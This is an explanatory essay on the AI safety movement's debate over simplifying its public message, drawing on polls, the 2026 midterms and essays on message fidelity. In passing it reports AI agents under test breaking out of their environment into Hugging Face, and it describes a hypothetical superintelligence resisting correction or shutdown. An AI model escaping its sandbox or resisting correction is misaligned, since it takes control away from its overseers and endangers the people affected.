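# Should AI safety simplify its public message or keep strict standards of argument?

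## What is the dispute about, and who takes which side?

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and activists who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Nobody speaks for all of it. Its members' concern with existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, sets them apart from other critics of AI. They usually fear a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms humans at practically all mental work, with goals that its makers failed to control. Since about 2023 much of the movement has tried to reach the general public, but its members disagree about how. Some want short, vivid messages that start from ordinary worries. Others think such messages would erode the movement's epistemic standards, meaning the norms that speakers say only what they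 believe, state how sure they are, give their reasons, and correct errors even when those errors help their own side.

Both views appear in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article by the journalist Celia Ford. ("Normies" is insiders' slang for everyone else.) Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told her there is "a huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are insiders and the rest of the world. Ford writes that he is wary of talking about existential risk to the "lowest common denominator" without some confidence that non-experts know enough to contribute productively. He offered no remedy. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, called this outlook "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" he sees in the AI safety community. He argued that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever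 organised constituencies take part will shape the law.

Critics of simplification dislike what Leicht calls lowest-common-denominator messaging, meaning messages that campaigners have simplified until anyone accepts them without background knowledge. Leicht was talking about what a lay audience can do with a difficult argument, while McCoy was talking about who has political weight when legislators write a bill, so they were not quite answering each other. Someone could accept both points and still be unsure what a leaflet should say.

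### From the inside game to the public

For most of its history, the AI safety movement played the inside game, seeking influence through experts, officials and companies. It largely left the outside game of public pressure to other causes. Ford traces this partly to a belief that a small group of very clever people, with enough money and computing power, could solve the problem without anyone's help or permission. Insiders also feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology they were worried about. That fear had some basis, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller that brought the warning to a wide readership, also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

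In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports less flattering explanations from people in the field. Jamie Bernardi told him that the rationalists, the online community from which much of the movement grew, mistrusted governments and doubted that societies could coordinate. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. A commenter on the rationalist forum LessWrong, where McLean's findings also appear as *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, offered a kinder explanation, suggesting that the early members were right to stay out of politics because they had so little aptitude for it that they would probably have failed and might have done damage.

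The inside game left the AI safety movement with awkward allies. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, told McLean that if people alarmed by climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong. Effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good, supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent, and outsiders now struggle to tell the two movements apart. Ford quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists a step to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil".

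AI safety advocates turned to the public in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) wanted everything shut down, and explained in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories named in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and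 Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote in a preamble that people find it hard to voice the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might "open up discussion".

Meanwhile, some insiders had begun to say that the movement's own habits were holding it back. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine said it relied too much on abstract theoretical argument, and eight said it was insular. Six thought it could communicate better with the wider world, and three said it had long underrated public opinion and legislation.

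Ford cites the complaints about theory and insularity in her case for a broader movement, but they support it less directly than one might think. The people who complained about theory were mostly objecting to the evidence behind the arguments, which they thought rested on loose analogies and untested assumptions. They would not have been satisfied by the same arguments in plainer English. Much of the complaint about insularity concerned neglected allies and disciplines, such as academic computer science, the social sciences, and the AI ethicists who study harms that AI does now. Only two of the eight had jargon in mind, for instance "p(doom)", a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. (The jargon has travelled all the same. At a US Senate forum in 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for theirs.)

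Critics of the messaging also disagreed about what was wrong with it. Four respondents thought some voices pushed views that were too extreme or too weird, while David Krueger thought his colleagues were too afraid of sensational phrases like "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention. McLean warns that his sample was not representative, and he could not get an interview with anyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which several respondents criticised. The complaints may also be out of date. One reader of Ford's article replied in Transformer that Anthropic and Redwood Research have now concretely demonstrated the problems that early researchers could only theorise about. Another reader, responding to an earlier Transformer piece on insularity, pointed out that the field's training organisations now recruit well beyond the old circles.

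MIRI changed its approach most sharply. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and for years it concentrated on technical research and on readers who might do such research. MIRI (2024) explained in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that it had put policy and communications first since 2023 because it had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time and had found the public more receptive than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, a member of its staff, disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing for stronger technical research aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories over philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, and met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. The movement had still not agreed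 on how to use public attention when it surged in the autumn of 2026.

### Four choices that people treat as one

People who argue about whether to simplify tend to be arguing about four choices at once: how simply to speak, how confidently to speak, which concerns to put first, and whom to address. These choices can be made separately, and much of the heat in the debate comes from treating them as one.

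Simplifying a message means leaving things out, which reduces message fidelity, the share of an idea, with its conditions and reasons, that survives being passed on. In a small example from the TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide ban must be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In the LessWrong discussion of McLean's survey, a commenter sympathetic to AI safety said he had raised the possibility of "nuking" data centres, and others had to correct this. If a proposal can lose its conditions on the movement's own forum, it is unlikely to keep them on television. But Yudkowsky's article was long and gave its reasons, so length alone did not prevent the distortion.

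How confident a message sounds is a separate question from how simple it is. The May 2023 statement was a single sentence, but by signing it, people claimed only that reducing the risk of extinction deserved priority, not that extinction was likely. Yudkowsky wrote at far greater length and was far more certain. Candour, which means saying in public exactly what one believes in private, is a third question. A candid forecaster may still be badly calibrated, meaning that his stated confidence does not match how often he turns out to be right.

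Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to present first. A campaigner can lead with extinction, jobs, children, surveillance or data centres, and be accurate about any of them. Framing becomes a problem when the opening concern isn't the speaker's own. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion worried about people who warn officials about AI-assisted bioweapons because it sounds normal, while privately thinking that an AI takeover is the likelier disaster. Such a warning may be true and still mislead the official about what the speaker fears.

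The last choice is whether to address the public or decision-makers, which is the old question of the outside game versus the inside game. It depends a good deal on the difference between concern and salience. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are, and salience is how high they rank the issue among all others. Elected officials have little reason to fear voters who worry about AI but vote on food prices.

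Leicht would welcome a change in which concerns come first, provided that separate groups with real constituencies do the campaigning. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he opposes any attempt to build a broad popular movement for AI safety, but recommends narrow organisations that campaign on the everyday issues of work, artists' copyright and the protection of children. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

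### The positions and who holds them

Akshyae Singh makes the plainest case for simplifying the message. He co-founded The Frame, an accelerator whose eight-week fellowship helps content creators bring AI safety to YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. He told Ford that the catastrophic risks are not hard to grasp and that he can explain them to his own parents. By her account, the subject becomes unintelligible when experts treat explaining it to lay people as an inconvenience. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, would also change the messengers. He wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" talking in their own communities.

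MIRI favours bluntness. Its *Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) set out to persuade the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide by "simply telling the truth as we know it". Most of the material would be basic and written mainly for policymakers, then for their advisers and the general public. MIRI declined to water down the message for the sake of alliances and did not plan to organise protests. It also wanted to keep addressing technical readers, because only they could hold it to a high standard, and it sought writers able to "restrict themselves to valid arguments". On this view, blunt speech is a way of keeping epistemic standards, so "simplicity against rigour" is an awkward description of the whole dispute.

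Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He devised a plan at the campaign group ControlAI for talking about extinction risk directly. He thinks most lawmakers and lay people have never heard the argument, while other organisations worry about respectability as though these people had heard it and needed persuading. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from the same year, offers a slightly different diagnosis, that the people who enforce AI policy mostly do not believe the problem exists. People who have never heard the argument only need to be told it, but those who disbelieve it may need better evidence or a more trusted speaker.

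McCoy would lead with everyday harms. He told Ford that rich technologists' talk of extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. He calls these the "symptoms" of a single disease, the unaccountable power of the people who own AI companies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the same side, as its title suggests. One crux is whether the symptoms and the disease really belong together. Ford presents loss of control as a natural extension of concentrated power and lost jobs. A reader who answered her in Transformer flatly rejected this, arguing that loss of control means an AI acting against its overseers, which is a separate problem from unemployment and has separate remedies. Shakeel Hashim takes a position between them in *AI populism's safety problem*.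 He thinks that using popular anger may be the only way to get existential risk a hearing, but that the coalition this would need has shaky foundations.

Finally, Leicht would keep addressing mostly experts and officials. He thinks the movement's best assets are its expert credibility and a public that already leans towards regulation, and that a clumsy mass campaign could damage both. The first danger he has in mind is movement capture, in which more popular causes join a movement and take over its agenda. The second is astroturfing, which is paid or organised activity that its sponsors present as spontaneous public support; even honest organising can be accused of it. The third is a radical flank, the most confrontational part of a movement, which may help its moderates or discredit them.

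All these people believe that the danger is real. Many outsiders do not, and they disagree about why anyone would say that it is. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed the public warnings as "propaganda" paid for with dark money, in effect accusing those behind them of bad faith. A stronger objection is that the warnings are sincere but wrong. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of McLean's survey argued that the classic arguments describe a kind of AI that does not exist, one that relentlessly pursues fixed goals, whereas today's language models learned from human writing, understand instructions and follow them. If that is correct, a better slogan would only spread a mistake faster. The demonstrations by Anthropic and Redwood Research are evidence against the claim that current models simply do as they are told, but they do not by themselves establish that a more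 capable system would escape control. The movement can answer this objection only with evidence, because the objection is not about wording.

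## Is AI safety losing the public debate?

People who want AI safety to simplify its message usually start by claiming that it is losing the public debate. That could mean that few people are worried, that people are worried but care more about other things, that officials do not listen, or that legislatures pass the wrong laws. In the United States, where the debate has been loudest, the first is false, because most Americans wanted AI to slow down in 2023 and still do. The other three are closer to the truth, although the situation changed on all three during 2026.

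### Concern came before the campaigns

American voters wanted AI slowed down before the movement had done much campaigning. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters in July 2023, four months after the open letter calling for a pause. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence. The poll's sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, is a think tank that favours caution, so a sceptic might suspect that the questions were slanted.

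But news organisations with no such stake have since found similar results. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

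Where pollsters have repeated a question over several years, worry has mostly risen by a few points a year. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025). In the Fox poll, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Workers' fear for their own jobs has risen faster. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for Gallup that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

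Fewer people express this worry when the pollster offers a calmer alternative. In 2025 Gallup asked adults whether AI was just the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use, or something very different that threatens to harm humans and society. Respondents split 49% to 49%, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% gave the calmer answer, compared with 35% of those who never used it. A single poll can't show whether familiarity reassures people or whether people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

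Fear of extinction is harder to measure because the figure depends so much on the wording. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, posted in the autumn of 2026 that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. But when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October which dangers carried a "high risk", only 33% of Americans said human extinction did. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of losing many jobs. It is far likelier that "could eventually", "somewhat likely" and "high risk" set three different thresholds, with about a third of Americans meeting the highest, than that belief in the danger fell from three-quarters to a third during three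 years of mounting alarm.

The worry also does not amount to support for a halt of the kind MIRI wants. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A majority wanted to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it altogether.

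### Why so few people name AI as the top problem

The usual measure of salience is a question that Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers don't read out a list of answers, and respondents may give more than one. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI, while 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. From May to July, the technology share was below half a percent.

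Nearly two-thirds of the country think AI is moving too fast, while one person in a hundred calls it a leading problem. Someone can honestly hold the first view and still not name AI as a leading problem, because the two questions are put differently. When an interviewer brings up AI, respondents only need to have an opinion, and they give up nothing by wanting more caution. Gallup has respondents name problems unprompted, and rent or the war with Iran is likely to come to mind before AI.

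Other polls fall between these extremes. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues by the share of registered voters who called each very important to their vote. The National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports an AP-NORC poll that asked registered voters what the next Congress should treat as a high priority. AI does worse the more a question makes respondents weigh it against other problems.

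| What the respondent had to do | Who answered | AI | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | Adults | about 80% "extremely" or "very" important | about the same for protecting workers | Los Angeles Times |
| Say whether an issue is very important to their vote | Registered voters | 44% | 84% for the economy | Pew Research Center |
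| Choose high priorities for the next Congress | Registered voters | about 40% for new AI laws | about 80% for living costs | National Herald |
| Name the country's most important problem, with no list | Adults | 1% | 31% for all economic problems together | Gallup |

The 1% is less damning than it sounds, because American politicians pay attention to other issues that score as low. In the same month, 1% of Gallup's respondents named crime, 1% abortion and 1% the environment or climate change, while less than half a percent named guns. On Pew's list, 46% of voters called abortion very important, 45% gun policy and 44% AI. AI ranked 22nd of the 39 issues on Shor's list, about level with crime. So by the autumn of 2026, AI ranked far below the economy but alongside issues that candidates have campaigned on for decades. The comparison overstates AI's standing in one respect, because abortion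 and guns have old, disciplined organisations and voters who will switch sides over that issue alone. None of these polls measures how many people would do that over AI.

Rankings also depend on what else is on the list. In a September Emerson College poll, AI regulation came immediately after immigration and gasoline prices (UA.News, *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*), much higher than eleventh or 22nd. Campaigners should probably not give much weight to any single rank.

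Salience seems to have risen quickly in the autumn, though the evidence is patchy. Shor reported that it rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Gallup's figure stayed at 1% from August to September, which is compatible with Shor's report. Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so the true share could have nearly tripled, from 0.5% to 1.4%, without changing the published figure. Its September poll also began on the first of the month, some days before the event that seems to have moved opinion.

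### The breach and the resignation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The AI safety movement had warned for years about systems that act outside their makers' control, and this was a real case of it. The break-in made some headlines and then mostly dropped out of the general news.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's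 estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to the British magazine Prospect.

The claim was not new. Prospect points out that Bostrom made it in 2014, Stephen Hawking made it repeatedly, and Yudkowsky and Soares had put it in the title of a book the year before. The magazine suggests that Coxon's posts may have been a last straw for a public already uneasy about the pace of change. Its other explanation is that audiences defer to the people who make the technology. It says that stories about rebellious machines, from *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films, have prepared people to believe these developers, and that journalists rarely ask how a software researcher would know the odds of extinction. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the article that critics of the industry get ignored or put in a "sceptics box".

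A simpler explanation is that the two stories differed in news value. Companies suffer hacks all the time, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. To see why it was alarming, readers had to know what an AI agent is and why this one should not have left the environment its makers put it in, but they needed no background to understand Coxon's claim. Safety advocates were also frustrated that the breach had received little attention, and when reporters finally called, many of them talked at once.

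Thezvi argues that AI companies discourage employees from discussing existential risk in public, so the most worried feel they have to resign before speaking out. If so, their warnings are hard to dismiss as marketing. Marketplace, an American business programme, credits the breakthrough to a combination of the hack, the resignation and insiders' alarming p(doom) figures.

Most of these explanations fail on their own. Deference to insiders and respect for people who sacrifice a job to speak out should both have helped Hinton, who is far more eminent than Coxon and left Google in 2023 to say much the same thing. A vivid claim about death should have helped Yudkowsky and Soares. The last-straw theory fits the timing, but it would fit any other trigger just as well. Unlike Hinton in 2023, Coxon had a recent incident to point to and three more years of rapid progress that anyone with a phone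 could see. The breach probably mattered more than its coverage suggests, because it made the resignation believable.

### Do officials listen?

The AI safety movement's standing in Washington fell sharply in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President J. D. Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing declaration. Both governments then removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

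Congress had not noticed much of a public outcry by spring 2026 either. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, 6% named AI or data centres and 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

By autumn the mood in Congress had changed. Soares told Intelligencer, in remarks that thezvi reproduces, that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but that a planned meeting with one representative had now turned into about six members of Congress "frantically asking a bunch of questions", such as how much time was left. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, with testimony from the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and from Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous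 commentator, sat through the whole hearing and was elated. By his account, the senators already knew the details of the Hugging Face breach, and all of them wanted new legislation and much tougher liability for developers. One asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Tenobrus plainly wanted the hearing to go well, and senators who turn up to question witnesses about rogue AI are not a random sample of the Senate. He also noticed that they talked about loss of control and loss of life, but not necessarily about human extinction. Even so, it is hard to imagine the same hearing in 2025. The senators kept returning to the breach, which the public had largely missed. A concrete incident with technical details seems to have had more effect on them than on television audiences.

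The White House has moved much less. Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax, and in September he had several technology executives sign what he described as a "constitution" under which they would regulate themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

### What the law says so far

The movement has mostly prevented losses in legislation. In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, lasting ten years in the House version. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. AI safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium, but so had governors, state attorneys general, child-protection groups and musicians, most of whom were not motivated by concern about superintelligence. The vote shows how unpopular it was to leave AI unregulated, but it is little evidence of how many senators accepted the case about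 existential risk.

States were still free to act, and that September California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed its own law in December, although Trump had signed an order earlier that month directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Neither side has won in Congress. Industry groups want one national system that overrides the states, and their opponents want to keep the states' power to set safeguards. This was still a key dispute among the groups that spent money on the 2026 elections, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch.

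### The midterms

The industry had set out to frighten politicians away from regulation. In August 2025 its supporters launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spends to elect allies and defeat opponents in both parties. Leading the Future raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The political arm of Public First, a group on the other side, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

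Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First had spent $15 million to support him. But the victory also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million after heavy pushback from OpenAI's staff. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

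By November both sides could claim some success. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported had won. They included Scott Wiener, the author of California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

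The industry had put most of its money on people who were going to win anyway, so those totals make it look more successful than it was. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED's reporting, summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its most embarrassing loss was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. AI-linked committees spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, according to different counts. Both networks also largely avoided the general election (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal records, cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

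Public First's record should also count for less, because Democrats won heavily everywhere and several Republicans it supported lost. The group also gets half its money from an AI company, which makes it an odd representative of public anger at AI companies.

Voters gave a clearer verdict on data centres. In May, Jones (2026) reported for Gallup, in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict construction and approved all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other trackers give slightly different numbers. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them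 a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Alex McCoy, who advocates leading with everyday harms, told WIRED that the result would end tax breaks for the builders, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

The 56% who called data centres a crucial or major issue were answering a prompt, as were Pew's 44%, and could give the same answer about any number of issues. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher.

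A vote against a data centre is also weak evidence that the voter worries about losing control of AI. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and let them explain any opposition in their own words. The researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry in general. Extinction did come up occasionally in the campaign. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked technology tycoons who build bunkers while warning that their own products might end humanity.

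### How much did messaging matter?

Better messaging explains little of the change in public concern. A large majority already favoured slowing AI development in July 2023, and the gradual rise since then has coincided with the spread of AI products into offices and schools, which would worry people with or without a campaign. Yudkowsky and Soares published the bluntly titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, but the following spring Gallup still found 1% or less naming technology as the country's main problem. The issue's importance to the public appears to have jumped only after a security breach and a resignation that nobody in the movement is known to have planned. Opposition to data centres drew on concerns about water, noise and electricity prices.

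Messages may still matter. Coxon's posts were themselves a short, frightening message. Supporters of simpler language can fairly say that when an event finally created an audience, the version that spread was the one without caveats.

The movement's earlier persuasion also seems to have prepared some officials to react. According to the newsletter thezvi, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, became convinced of existential risk by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and so was ready to respond when the breach and the resignation came. He is only one congressman, and the newsletter sympathises with the book's position. But he was persuaded by a whole book, which gives little support to the view that length was the problem. Only controlled experiments can separate the effect of wording from the effect of events. Polls cannot, because everyone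 heard the news and the slogans at the same time.

At the end of 2026, AI safety is losing mainly on legislation. The public is worried, AI has become an election issue of middling importance, and Congress has started asking questions, but the movement has not won a federal law. Its wording may not be the main obstacle. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded his opponents after the election that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A determined minority can block a bill that most voters want, and the president can veto it.

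## What does a movement lose when it simplifies its message?

If wording explains as little of the recent change in opinion as the polls suggest, campaigners shouldn't sacrifice much for a catchier message. People who defend strict standards think the movement would lose a lot. They argue that audiences take away a different idea from a shortened message, that slogans throw away the advantage of being right, that campaigning makes the campaigners reason worse, and that warnings tied to specific dates will discredit the movement once those dates pass. The essays these arguments most often draw on appeared between 2007 and 2021, before AI safety had much of a public audience. Several are about other subjects, such as career advice or the 2016 American election, so applying them to AI requires some care.

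### From a hundred words to five

In *You Get About Five Words* (2019), Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong website, made rough estimates of how much a person can communicate to groups of different sizes. Someone who talks to a colleague for three hours every working day gets through about 4.3 million words a year and can clear up misunderstandings as they arise. Ten people might each read a few books, or about 200,000 words. A hundred people won't all read the same books, so they have perhaps several blog posts in common. A thousand people have about one post in common, and anyone who wants to coordinate thousands gets about five words.

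Arnold admits at the top of the post that he made the numbers up. *You get about.… how many words exactly?*, a reply from February 2026, objects that he never explains why the limit should be five words, how far off that figure might be, or why it applies to thousands of people rather than hundreds or millions. Readers have to take the figures on trust, but the general idea that a message must get shorter as its audience grows is easier to accept, because a crowd has less reading in common than two colleagues do.

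To see what goes missing on the way down, suppose a careful speaker puts the case for worrying about AI like this:

> If companies keep building more capable AI, they may build a superintelligence within ten years. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. If it pursued other goals, it would have a reason to resist being corrected or switched off, because either would stop it from achieving them. If it also had enough access to computers, money and people, we might be unable to stop it. I think the chance that such a system kills everyone within ten years is a little above 10%. Other experts think the chance is far smaller. The risk would fall if governments slowed development until safety research caught up.

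An editor could cut this statement three times:

| Version | What the cut removed |
|---|---|
| "There is a better than one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, because companies are racing to build a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control." | Both conditions (that development continues and that the system gets enough access), the reason it might resist correction, the disagreement among experts, and the remedy. "I think" has become "there is". |
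| "AI could kill us all within ten years." | The probability and the last remaining reason. |
| "AI will kill us all." | The period and the word "could". |

The speaker doesn't believe the final version, because someone who puts the chance of extinction a little above 10% thinks AI probably won't kill us all. The middle version is consistent with the speaker's opinion, but "could" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or nine in ten.

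Something similar happened to the warnings of September 2026. In a post of about fifty words supporting Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger gave a probability, marked it as his personal view, set a period of ten years and gave a reason, which was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making its goals match what people intend). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), addressing the television presenter who had interviewed Coxon. But Coxon had written only that AI "could" do so by then. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, and at anything near 10% he could agree with Marcus's title.

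Hubinger's post had 37.2 million views when Marcus reproduced it, which shows that a message can keep its caveats, including a number, a time period and a reason, and still reach a large audience when current events favor it. That doesn't refute Arnold, who was writing about what large groups can act on together, and a view count can't show how many people remembered anything beyond "kill all humans".

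### When does a simplification mislead?

Every summary leaves something out, so a more useful test is whether a listener who acts on the short version would act the same way on the long one. A voter deciding whether to support a law that slows AI development would probably make the same choice after hearing the first cut in the table as after hearing the full statement. She might not after hearing "AI will kill us all", because she could reasonably conclude that no law will help. Even the first cut, though fair to the voter, can mislead a legislator drafting the law, because it leaves out which systems to cover and what would make them safer.

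By this test, instructions lose less than predictions when shortened. One reviewer of Arnold's post, who had been writing a weekly Covid newsletter, shortened his own advice to "Outside, social distance, wear mask." That omits all the epidemiology, but someone who followed it in 2020 would have behaved much like someone who had read every issue. A comparable slogan for AI might be "Slow AI until it's safe". It contains no probability that people could misstate, but it also gives no reason to slow down, so it will persuade only people who already have one.

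A lie can pass the test of leading people to the same decision as an honest account. A campaigner who believes the risk is 10% but announces 90% may produce the same vote that the honest figure would have. So speakers must also believe what they say. Even that is not enough when a campaigner warns officials about bioweapons but privately fears an AI takeover more. The officials will pay to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, when the campaigner would rather they regulated the training of AI models.

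Investors also hear these warnings and may respond in the opposite way from voters. Marcus believes the warnings have mostly enriched AI companies, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone announces that the technology could kill everyone. He offers no measurement of this, and investors have had many other reasons to put money into AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which helped inspire OpenAI, is long and heavily qualified, so if its readers drew the wrong lesson, simplification wasn't the cause.

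### The careful version nobody reads

The Centre for Effective Altruism became sceptical of the mass media years before AI safety advocates had to decide how to use them. Kerry Vaughan (2017) explained its reasoning in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. He ranked ways of spreading an idea by how much of it reaches the audience intact. This depends on how many ideas the method can carry, how deeply it can cover them, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A political row on Twitter fails on all four counts, while a long conversation or a conference lasting several days does well on all of them.

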